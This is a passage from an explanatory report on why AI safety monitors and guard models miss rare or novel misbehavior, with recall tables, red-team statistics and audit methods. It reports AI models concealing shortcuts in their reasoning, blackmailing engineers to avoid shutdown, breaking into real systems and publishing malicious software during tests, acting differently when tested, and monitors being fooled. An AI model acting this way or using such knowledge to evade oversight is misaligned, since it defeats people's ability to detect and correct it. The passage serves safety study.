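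| Guard model | Indirect wording flagged | Direct wording flagged | Blunt wording flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

For Llama Guard 3, this corresponds to a fall in d' from about 3.9 for blunt wording to 1.3 for indirect wording. Indirect wording alone can therefore weaken detection almost as much as novelty did in MOOD, even when the kind of harm is familiar. These guard models check what users ask for, so the exact figures may not apply to monitors that read agents' actions.

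Training can remove much of the effect. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on some of the requests and tested it on others, measuring recall only on indirect requests that the protected model would have answered. Recall rose from 24% to 42% after training on the original wordings, and to 98% after training on all three wordings. But the guard model then flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because it had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. When Karne added harmless requests in all three wordings, that figure fell to about 1% and recall fell to 89%. A guard model seems to treat any style that appears under only one label in training as evidence for that label.

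Some familiar failures are hard even for larger models to detect. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports recall of only about 14% on harmful advice, one of the categories the models were meant to recognize. A model with 8 billion parameters did as badly as one with 4 million. The paper attributes the low recall to the category itself, because harmful advice reads much like harmless advice and overlaps with other listed harms.

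Insecure code in MOOD looks like the opposite case, a failure that is new but not especially subtle. MOOD and AutoMonitor-Bench took their insecure code from the same source. MOOD's guard models, which had no labelled examples of it, caught none. Yang and colleagues' model caught 41% of that category before its extra training and all of it afterwards. Subtlety does not easily explain the gap between catching none and catching all. The trained model may have learned quirks of that dataset instead of how to spot security holes, but either way, the examples contained signs that a monitor could learn.

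Other studies do not separate the effect of missing training examples from that of subtle failures. *AgentHazard* (2026) tested ready-made guard models on harmful tasks split into steps that each looked harmless. The best model flagged 27% of the complete tasks. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all flagged between 15% and 17%, and the researchers infer that the cause is the training data rather than model size. But the tasks are subtle by design, so a lack of suitable examples may be only part of the reason.

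*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91% on public harmful prompts to 34% on newly written ones. Another guard model, IBM's Granite Guardian, lost only 6.5 percentage points, so the new prompts can't have been much harder for every model. Qwen3Guard's training data may have included the public prompts or close variants of them.

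Harmful requests on a new topic can still resemble those a guard model was trained on. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) tested a small guard model after removing four risk topics from its training data. The model did about as well as before on three of them, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62%. Most harmful requests presumably share signs of bad intent whatever their subject, but a request to copy a book can look friendly. Such shared signs probably also explain why MOOD's guard model coped with controlling replies.

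### How much does the number of examples matter?

The predator's rule and the research on search images both suggest that a monitor will miss a larger share of uncommon failures than of common ones, even when it has a few examples of the uncommon kind to learn from. Researchers could test this directly by training several guard models on the same benign transcripts and the same careless deletions, varying only the number of examples of disabled logs, and measuring recall on disabled logs at a fixed false alarm rate. No published study appears to have done this.

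Several studies come close to testing whether monitors miss a kind of misbehavior because it was rare in training. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that guard models' performance varied widely between categories of risk and suggests that some categories were too scarce in their training data. It did not vary that scarcity, so the weak categories may just be harder to detect. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that learn without labels, training them on sequences of computer commands of which 50%, 1% or none were malicious. None of the methods performed reliably on such imbalanced data. But the study changed the share of all malicious examples together, so it tested the effect of their overall base rate in training, not the effect of one kind being rare.

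*Rapid Response* (2024) tested how often new jailbreak attempts succeeded after a guard model had seen a few examples of each of several jailbreak strategies. One example of each strategy cut the success rate of new attempts using the same strategies more than 15-fold, and further examples reduced it more. Every strategy had the same number of examples, so the test does not show what happens when one strategy has a single example and another has thousands.

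Even so, the first few examples seem to matter most. Twenty Swahili conversations removed most of the Mahalanobis detector's false alarms, and 50 to 100 labelled runs of each class restored most of the performance that Advani's detector had lost in a new setting. A monitor may therefore do much better on a kind of failure that is rare in its training data than on one that is absent, as long as training gives the few examples enough weight.

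A few examples of each kind of failure help less when there are very many kinds. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026) tested monitors that use a small set of fixed rules against attacks on agents. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 135 attacks got past the monitor. About 60% of them shared no pattern with any other, and the largest group of similar attacks accounted for less than 7%, so uncommon kinds of attack together made up most of what the monitor missed. Writing new rules based on that model's own attacks did not raise recall, because no set of eight rules could cover more than 27% of those attacks.

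## What is left after caught failures are trained away

Companies can use the failures a monitor catches to train both the monitor and the agents. If the training works, those failures become rarer. The failures the monitor misses stay as common as before, because nobody knows to train against them. They therefore make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Similarly, predators that concentrate on a common form of prey leave more of the uncommon forms alive.

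### How recall falls from round to round

The running example has 90 familiar and 10 novel cases a day, and the monitor again catches 90.8% of the familiar ones and 2.8% of the novel ones. We assume each round of training removes 90% of the familiar misbehavior and none of the novel.

| Rounds of training | Familiar cases per day | Novel cases per day | Overall recall | Misses per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
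| 0 | 90 | 10 | 82% | 18 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 44% | 10.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 9.8 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 10 | 3.6% | 9.7 |

The monitor has not changed, but the cases it was good at catching have nearly disappeared. The training is still worthwhile, since it removes 90% of all misbehavior and almost halves misses. However, the company will probably overestimate its progress, because the monitor used to flag 82 real cases a day and now flags about one every three days, a fall of 99.6%.

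Published improvements could be exaggerated in the same way. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Much of that improvement may be real, but a test that misses some kinds of cheating will overstate the improvement if training mostly removed the kinds the test catches.

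The monitor in the example still flags about two novel cases a week, along with 10,000 false alarms a day. Reviewers who read 500 alerts a day in random order would come across a novel case about once every ten weeks. If they recognized it, developers could look for more examples and train against that behavior.

The result is worse if training removes only the cases the monitor catches, rather than all familiar cases. The monitor misses about 8 of the 90 familiar cases each day, and training may leave these in place if they look different enough from the others. If it does, one round that removes 90% of the caught cases lowers overall recall from 82% to 31%, and the company still misses 18 cases a day no matter how many rounds it runs.

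### Penalties on written reasoning

Training can also change what a failure looks like. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, that accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

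For a monitor that reads only the reasoning and can catch only the shortcuts mentioned there, the highest possible recall fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. The number of silent shortcuts may have grown faster than their share. If shortcuts became 26% more common overall, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in vocabulary therefore probably overstates how much open cheating declined.

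In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

In the Google run, the model took the same sort of shortcut but gave fewer signs of it, which lowers d' for a monitor that depends on those signs. This differs from the numerical case, where a new kind of failure became dominant.

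OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning could make the reasoning less useful for catching misbehavior. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite four later studies with similar findings. Their own experiments show that a model's reasoning can conceal a failure even if training doesn't penalize the reasoning.

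Yan and Hewitt trained two versions of each of three models on three tasks. One version earned reward for following the instructions, such as staying within a word limit, and the other for something else, such as exceeding the limit. The second version took the rewarded shortcut 87% of the time on average, but a monitor that read its reasoning flagged only 18% of those cases. Some answers ran to three times the word limit even though the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it.

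The monitor saw the instructions and the reasoning but not the answer, so the 18% shows only how little the reasoning revealed. A monitor that read whole transcripts could have done better, since a simple word count would have exposed the long answers. The rewards were also unusually perverse. In the coding task, a solution earned reward only if it passed some tests and failed others. In ordinary training, correct solutions usually earn reward too, even when the reward is flawed.

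Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) started with a small coding model that had learned to hide its failures under pressure from a monitor. The monitor flagged 1.4% of its cheating solutions and 2.9% of the others, so d' was slightly below zero. Further training rewarded reasoning that made the model's final answer easier to predict, without using the monitor's verdicts. The monitor then flagged 37.4% of cheating solutions and 3.9% of the others, a d' of about 1.4, so it could distinguish the two better but still missed most of the cheating.

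The effect of such pressure probably also depends on how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found little of this control in leading models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase that control. The researchers expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable, though they call their measures imperfect proxies.

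Companies can reduce the pressure by keeping a monitor's verdicts out of the training reward. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes avoiding incentives for obfuscation as part of designing the company's internal monitoring. But developers still act on what monitors find, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. Choosing between a few versions of a model selects much less strongly than applying a penalty at every training step, but it still favors versions whose failures go unnoticed.

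### Comparing hidden failures to camouflage

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares training away caught failures to the evolution of camouflage. "Defeat device" is a legal term for a component such as Volkswagen's emissions software, which detected laboratory tests and reduced pollution only during them. By Ferrara's definition, an AI system has a defeat device if some feature of its input distinguishes tests from real use, its behavior changes with that feature without anyone disclosing this, and it scores better in tests as a result.

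Ferrara argues that training can produce defeat devices that nobody designed. Training reinforces whatever earns a good score, so behavior that raises the score tends to survive if the grader doesn't detect it. Camouflaged prey likewise survive without knowing they are hidden. Ferrara limits the analogy to this shared structure and does not claim that AI systems have biological fitness, mental states or a drive to preserve themselves.

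The paper leaves open how such selection would work inside a particular model. It also relies on earlier experiments, and Ferrara acknowledges that the results of the most important ones vary substantially with the wording of the prompts.

A monitor can miss a failure that involves no defeat device. For example, an agent that conceals every failed booking, in both tests and real use, does not meet Ferrara's definition of one. The basic selection argument therefore requires fewer assumptions than Ferrara's theory, but it implies only that missed failures will persist, not that they will become more common.

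Prey that predators overlook, like the digital moths that the blue jays missed, reproduce and become more common. Misbehaviors do not reproduce, so the novel failures in the numerical example stay at 10 a day.

Reinforcement learning that penalizes a familiar shortcut can make a hidden one more common, because it changes how likely a model is to try each approach to a task, and those probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose a model works honestly 50% of the time, takes the familiar shortcut 45% of the time and the hidden shortcut 5%. If the penalty removes 90% of the familiar shortcuts and the other two approaches grow in proportion, honest work rises to 87% and the hidden shortcut to 9%.

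Honest work gains the most in this example. But if the task is too hard to do honestly, the hidden shortcut earns more reward, and further training will make it more common. Training doesn't reinforce a missed failure that earns no reward, such as an accidental deletion, so the analogy with surviving prey fits cheating better than it fits careless mistakes.

Selection might also act on whole AI systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection can act on any systems that compete and vary, and that companies will copy the more capable designs. A hidden failure could then spread because it belongs to a useful model, even if the failure contributes nothing to the model's success.

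Developers can also change a monitor much faster than natural selection can change a predator. More varied training raised the recall of Feng and colleagues' guard model to 41% on hidden tool calls, a kind of failure absent from its training. With that recall on novel failures, the monitor in the numerical example would end up missing about six cases a day instead of nearly ten.

### Training that removes other failures too

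The numerical example also assumes that training against familiar failures does not reduce novel ones. If each round removed half of the novel cases too, the monitor would miss only about one case a day after three rounds. Its overall recall would still fall to about 9%, so a monitor can have low recall even when little misbehavior remains.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this wider effect. Anthropic had previously found that models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to the companion post, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, but no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in that evaluation.

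Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* summarizes experiments in which training a model on examples of good behavior reduced its blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the same examples also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%.

The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which the user, not the model, faced an ethical dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by violating norms or undermining oversight, and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the blackmail test, so training on advice changed how the model acted in a quite different situation.

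Kutasov and colleagues already knew about the blackmail and could measure whether each method reduced it. Their result shows that training can affect behavior well beyond its examples, but it doesn't show that training removes failures nobody has noticed. The companion post also reports that newer Claude models kept improving on other behaviors in an automated assessment. This is closer to the evidence needed, but those models differ in many ways, and the assessment can only measure the behaviors it covers.

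Other evidence suggests that the benefits may be narrow. A model might learn what graders reward in one setting without becoming less likely to misbehave elsewhere. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated this possibility in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. They trained copies on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewarded, then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

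| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what the documents said about the grader. If training against a caught failure changes only how a model expects to be graded, the model may still misbehave where it expects no penalty. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so released models may behave differently.

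Training against one failure can make others worse. Ferrara cites a study that tested four ways to reduce bias in ten language models. Reducing one bias significantly worsened others in 31.5% of evaluations. Later training on other tasks might also undo an improvement. Anthropic used AI agents to find ways of training away ten alignment failures, but did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

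Some of the remaining failures are familiar. Anthropic traced the unauthorized access to real computer systems in its 2026 cybersecurity tests partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which it had described in its reports on earlier models. Training may therefore remove much less than 90% of a familiar failure in each round. If it removed only 32%, as the training examples without deliberation did for blackmail, the monitor in the numerical case would still have an overall recall of 68% after three rounds, and familiar failures would outnumber novel ones by almost three to one.

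## What red-teaming and audits reveal about missed failures

A monitor raises no alert for the failures it misses, so companies look for them by trying to provoke misbehavior before release, reading samples of the transcripts the monitor did not flag, comparing one monitor with another, and asking outsiders to check their conclusions.

### Red-team scores and recall in use

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. A red team might give an agent an impossible task to see whether it cheats, or have a model act out sabotage to test whether a monitor catches it.

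The share of red-team cases that a monitor catches is easy to mistake for its recall. If s_1, s_2 and so on are the shares of each kind of misbehavior among the cases, and r_1, r_2 and so on are the monitor's recall on each kind, then

score = s_1 × r_1 + s_2 × r_2 + …

A monitor's recall on a red-team test can differ from its recall in use because testers choose the test's mix of familiar and novel failures, while the mix in use depends on what agents do. The monitor in the running example catches 90.8% of familiar cases and 2.8% of novel ones, for an overall recall of 82% in use. On a red-team set of 98 familiar cases and 2 novel ones, it would score 89%. If half the cases were novel, it would score 47%. Testers mostly write the failures they can imagine, which tend to resemble failures somebody has already seen, so red-team scores seem more likely to be too high than too low.

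In a prototype test built by METR, an agent works on an ordinary task while also carrying out a hidden side task, and a monitor tries to detect the side task. The test had six main tasks and nine side tasks, and METR set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of innocent runs. The strongest monitors almost always caught side tasks that required a lot of visible activity, such as installing and running an unrelated tool. They did worse on side tasks that took one small action, some of which a human reader would probably have missed too. The same monitors would have scored lower on a test set with more of these small side tasks.

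METR says one of the test's main limitations is that it used a small number of tasks with little variety. In most runs the agents also made little effort to hide what they were doing, so it is unclear how well the scores would apply to agents that tried harder to hide it.

A red team can estimate how much variety it has left to find. The Good–Turing estimate, which grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War, uses the number of kinds that have turned up exactly once:

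chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen once / total cases

Suppose a red team collects 200 failures, sorts them by kind, and finds 30 kinds with only one example each. The chance that its next failure will be of a new kind is then about 15%. If nearly every kind has many examples, the team has probably found all the kinds its methods can find. But the estimate applies only to that team using the same methods. A team that tests only coding tasks could get an estimate near zero and still know nothing about how agents fail at airline bookings.

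Red-teaming has a large advantage over waiting for failures to happen, because testers can create situations that seldom arise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic later simulated the most worrying incident and reports that the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of simulated attempts. Two newer models did so in roughly 30%.

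The behavior was probably rare in the original runs because the situation was rare. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Once testers know about such a situation, they can study it as often as they like. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. The company has since added such a test, and thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

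### What a clean set of tests rules out

Suppose a company runs n tests, drawn at random from its agents' actual work, and finds no misbehavior. If the true rate of misbehavior is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

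The table compares this limit with the chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 transcripts.

| Random tests | Highest rate that a clean result leaves open | Chance of seeing the 1-in-100,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 95% |

The running example has this rate, with 10 novel cases in a million transcripts a day. A company that ran 10,000 tests before release would have a 90% chance of finding no such cases. Finding none would also be consistent with as many as 300 cases a day.

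Even this limit assumes that the grader recognizes every failure in the tests. If it catches only a share R of them, the limit rises to about 3 / (n × R). The monitor in the example has a recall of 2.8%, so it could raise no alerts in 10,000 tests even if 1% of them contained a novel failure.

The tests also have to be independent. Four of the six runs that Anthropic found were attempts at the same exercise, and the agent attacked the same company in all four. If a failure depends on the situation, running each of ten exercises 1,000 times may reveal little more than running each once or twice.

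A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. When this happens, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the rate of misbehavior in tests but not in use.

### Extrapolating from small samples

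Researchers can sometimes estimate the rate of a failure too rare to appear in their tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does this using each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the behavior when it answers that query. Two queries may both get safe answers in a test even though one has a one-in-a-billion chance of going wrong and the other has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Elicitation probabilities capture this difference, which a simple count of failures would miss.

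The method applies extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to the highest elicitation probabilities in the sample to predict the highest ones in a larger sample. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers.

| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
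| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | Extrapolated |

The three measured points lie on a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales. If the line continues, a company that serves a million queries should expect about one of them to go wrong at least a tenth of the time, even though none of the few thousand queries it tested came close to that rate. According to the paper, testing billions of queries before release is impractical, but forecasting for billions only requires extending the line a little further.

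*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a similar forecast. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

The researchers took 309 queries, each in 25 paraphrases, and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 to forecast the worst risks in the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable at several levels of harm. The test was fairly easy, though, because the larger set was only a little over twice the size of the smaller one and, if the split was random, nearly every query had paraphrases in both.

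Both methods assume that future queries will resemble the sampled ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* expresses the hope that this holds for many kinds of risk, and suggests updating the forecasts after release as real queries come in. Such updates would help with gradual changes, but they would not have warned Anthropic about an exercise with an accidental internet connection, because no query in the sample would have described such an exercise.

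Researchers also have to decide which behavior to measure and be able to recognize it. Extrapolation is therefore most useful for familiar failures that are rare, and it gives no estimate for failures nobody has thought to measure.

### Auditing what the monitor passes

After release, a company can estimate how much misbehavior its monitor misses by reading a random sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag. In the running example, about one unflagged transcript in 55,000 contains misbehavior, so an audit of 1,000 a day would include a case about every 55 days.

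The company would have to run such an audit for a long time to learn anything definite. After 55 days, there would be a 37% chance that the auditors had found no misbehavior. By the 3/n rule, a clean result at that point would be consistent with up to 54 misses a day, or a recall as low as 60%. The auditors also have to recognize misbehavior when they read it. If they overlooked 30% of cases, as the radiologists in the clinic did, they would find one about every 79 days. The company can measure this error rate by adding known cases to the sample.

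Auditors can find misses faster by concentrating on transcripts that the monitor almost flagged. The next table compares the two approaches, assuming that the scores for benign transcripts, familiar cases and novel cases form bell curves of equal width.

| Where the 1,000 daily transcripts come from | Familiar miss about every | Novel miss about every |
|---|---|---|
| All unflagged transcripts | 120 days | 102 days |
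| The 10,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores | 3 days | 44 days |

Familiar misses are 40 times as easy to find when auditors read cases the monitor scored near its threshold. Novel misses are only about twice as easy to find this way, because the monitor gives most of them scores similar to those of ordinary work. If the monitor gave a kind of failure unusually low scores, as some guard models did with insecure code, auditors who read only cases near the threshold would never find it.

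A company can combine the approaches if it corrects for the uneven sampling. If auditors read one in ten of the high-scoring transcripts and one in a thousand of the rest, each case they find in the first group represents about 10 misses, and each case in the second about 1,000. A single discovery in the second group can therefore change the estimate a great deal. This instability reflects how little the company knows about those transcripts.

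### Comparing two monitors

A company with two monitors can use the same reasoning ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then fish again. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

Suppose that one monitor catches n1 real cases, another catches n2, and m cases appear in both groups. If the monitors' errors are independent, the second should catch the same share of the first one's cases as it does of all N cases. That means m / n1 = n2 / N, so

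N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

If the first monitor catches 82 cases, the second catches 50, and 41 appear in both groups, the estimated total is 82 × 50 / 41 = 100 cases, including an estimated 9 that neither monitor caught. People would first have to remove false alarms, since the formula works only with real cases.

The estimate is too low if the two monitors tend to miss the same cases. Suppose the company in the running example adds a second guard model with the same recall as the first on both familiar and novel cases. Each monitor catches 82 cases a day. Even if their errors are independent within each kind, they have about 74 cases in common, because both concentrate on the familiar ones. The formula then gives

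N ≈ 82 × 82 / 74 ≈ 91

The company would think that its first monitor missed 9 cases a day when it actually missed 18. The estimate consists almost entirely of familiar cases and leaves out nearly all of the 10 novel ones. If the two models also made similar errors on familiar cases, as the guard models in MOOD's ensemble did, they might both catch the same 80 cases, and the estimate would fall to 84.

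The opposite error happens when one monitor specializes in what the other misses. Suppose an anomaly detector catches 12 cases, and the guard model caught only 6 of them. The formula then gives 82 × 12 / 6 = 164, above the true total of 100. An overestimate is less dangerous than an underestimate, but it could lead a company to have reviewers look for cases that don't exist.

People can take the place of the second monitor. OpenAI's internal monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, so m equaled n2. The formula then gives N = n1, which would mean the monitor missed nothing, but it undercounts when both detectors tend to catch the same failures. Employees notice conspicuous failures more easily, and the monitor presumably detects them more easily too.

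### How Anthropic found its incidents

Anthropic's break-ins came to light differently. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its past test runs, and the next day it found three incidents, the earliest from April. A fourth, found in August, dated from January.

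In every case, an earlier warning could have come from another source. Anthropic writes that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that watching the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner. The runs also lacked the misuse monitoring normally applied to released models. Two of the three organizations affected by the first three incidents had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The public registry's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only through its July search.

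The misbehavior in these examples went unseen because nobody was looking closely at those runs, so they are weak evidence of a working monitor's recall. Anthropic therefore tested how several monitors would have handled the transcripts.

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Caught the behaviors reliably |
| Misuse classifiers for Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three main incidents |
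| Auto mode's classifiers | Would have blocked two of the three |
| New offline monitors that read the model's reasoning | Missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others |

The offline monitors were designed to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness, including incidents like this one. They missed it because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and they treated that claim as true. Auto mode hides the agent's commentary from its classifier to avoid this kind of error. Anthropic had already seen the incidents in the table when it tested the monitors, so the good results don't show how the same monitors would perform on incidents it hadn't anticipated.

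Anthropic had already seen milder forms of this failure, but the company had not foreseen the situation in which the failure occurred, or how much harm a known weakness could do there.

Monitors sometimes work as intended. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to an OpenAI incident report in which an agent reached an outside chatbot through the internet's address-lookup system. OpenAI's monitor flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, though the run continued for another two and a half hours. Rein argues that current AI systems are still fairly bad at hiding misbehavior, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. Such evidence is encouraging for audits too, because an auditor can find a missed failure only if the record still contains signs of it. Rein warns that incidents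 will stop leaving this evidence if agents learn to tamper with the systems that keep the records.

### What METR's reviews concluded

Outside reviewers have questioned whether Anthropic would notice the failures it has not yet found. METR (2025) reviewed the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and judged that some of the report's conclusions might be overconfident, including those about how reliable monitoring is.

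METR (2026) made a more specific criticism in a March review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe made possible by the model's misbehavior was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests meant to reveal bad tendencies. METR knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and inferred that similar behavior might remain undiscovered. This is an informal version of the two-monitor comparison, without the numbers needed for an estimate. METR added that its confidence was based partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against conspicuous disasters but weaker evidence against failures that people would not notice.

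In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic considers it very unlikely that severe, pervasive misalignment has escaped notice. For misalignment that depends on context, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. This distinction fits the sampling problem, since almost any set of tests will reveal a tendency that appears everywhere, but 10,000 tests will usually miss one that appears in one situation in 100,000.

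Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, but they based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

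This review was an expert judgment and did not measure how much the monitors miss. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but METR states that there were no redactions and that its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

More access would help with the narrow problem of counting misses. For its separate investigation of the four break-ins, METR has an agreement with Anthropic that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. With enough such transcripts, an outside group could draw its own random sample and estimate a miss rate without relying on the company's monitors to choose what it reads. Access would not settle every question, because researchers disagree about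 what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that good results on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the models to do well on them.
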